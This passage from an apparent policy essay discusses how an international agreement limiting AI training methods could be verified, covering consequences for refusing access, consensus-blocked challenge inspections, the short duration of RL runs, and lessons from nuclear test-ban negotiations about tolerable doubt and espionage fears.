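Refusing access has to carry consequences, or every violator would refuse. Baker and colleagues say an agreement could presume that refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make refusal a violation in itself. The MIRI draft would require a state to power off chips whenever the agreement's technical body can't get enough assurance about their use. This is fitting because it stops the activity in doubt without requiring proof of guilt. A state with a genuine military secret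 to protect should still be able to offer another way to resolve the doubt.

The draft's fourth step is weak because the governing council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. Even without a veto, states may hesitate to accuse each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections for decades, but Baker and colleagues report, citing a 2021 source, that no state had used them.

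Speed is another difficulty. R1-Zero's RL run took about eight days. Waiting five days for an answer and another day for access would use up most of that time, even if the council decided at once. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, a computer scientist at Western University, argues that inspectors who detect a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provide information but no warning. For short RL runs, an agreement would need inspectors with standing access, or consequences that still matter after training ends, such as a ban on using the model.

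### How much doubt to accept

Nuclear testing shows how governments have dealt with rules they couldn't verify with certainty. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven.

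Daley recounts that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared from inspectors, rather than a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the negotiations for a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban correctly pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology and on whether the state could build the cavity secretly and hide other traces. Opponents assumed that most of these conditions would favor a cheating state, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that the evidence narrowed the range of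 reasonable positions but didn't determine how much risk was acceptable.

Negotiators of a rule on training methods would likewise have to decide how small an RL run inspectors must be able to detect, how often inspectors may miss one, and whether a 69% chance of a violation is enough to send them to a site. Scientists can measure error rates, but governments have to decide how many false accusations they would accept to catch one more violator. Opponents of the agreement could point to a run too small to detect and call the whole rule unverifiable.

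More intrusive inspections don't necessarily resolve such disputes. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of espionage limits access, the resulting doubt leads to demands for more access, and those demands increase the fear. He is writing about limits on computing power, but the problem is probably worse for limits on training methods, because the reward code and practice tasks that would best show whether a developer complied are also among its most valuable secrets.

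Daley suggests that governments, companies and independent scientists test verification methods together before their negotiating positions harden, and publish the error rates without explaining how to evade the checks. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that timetable and proposes short rounds of testing, which could start unofficially.
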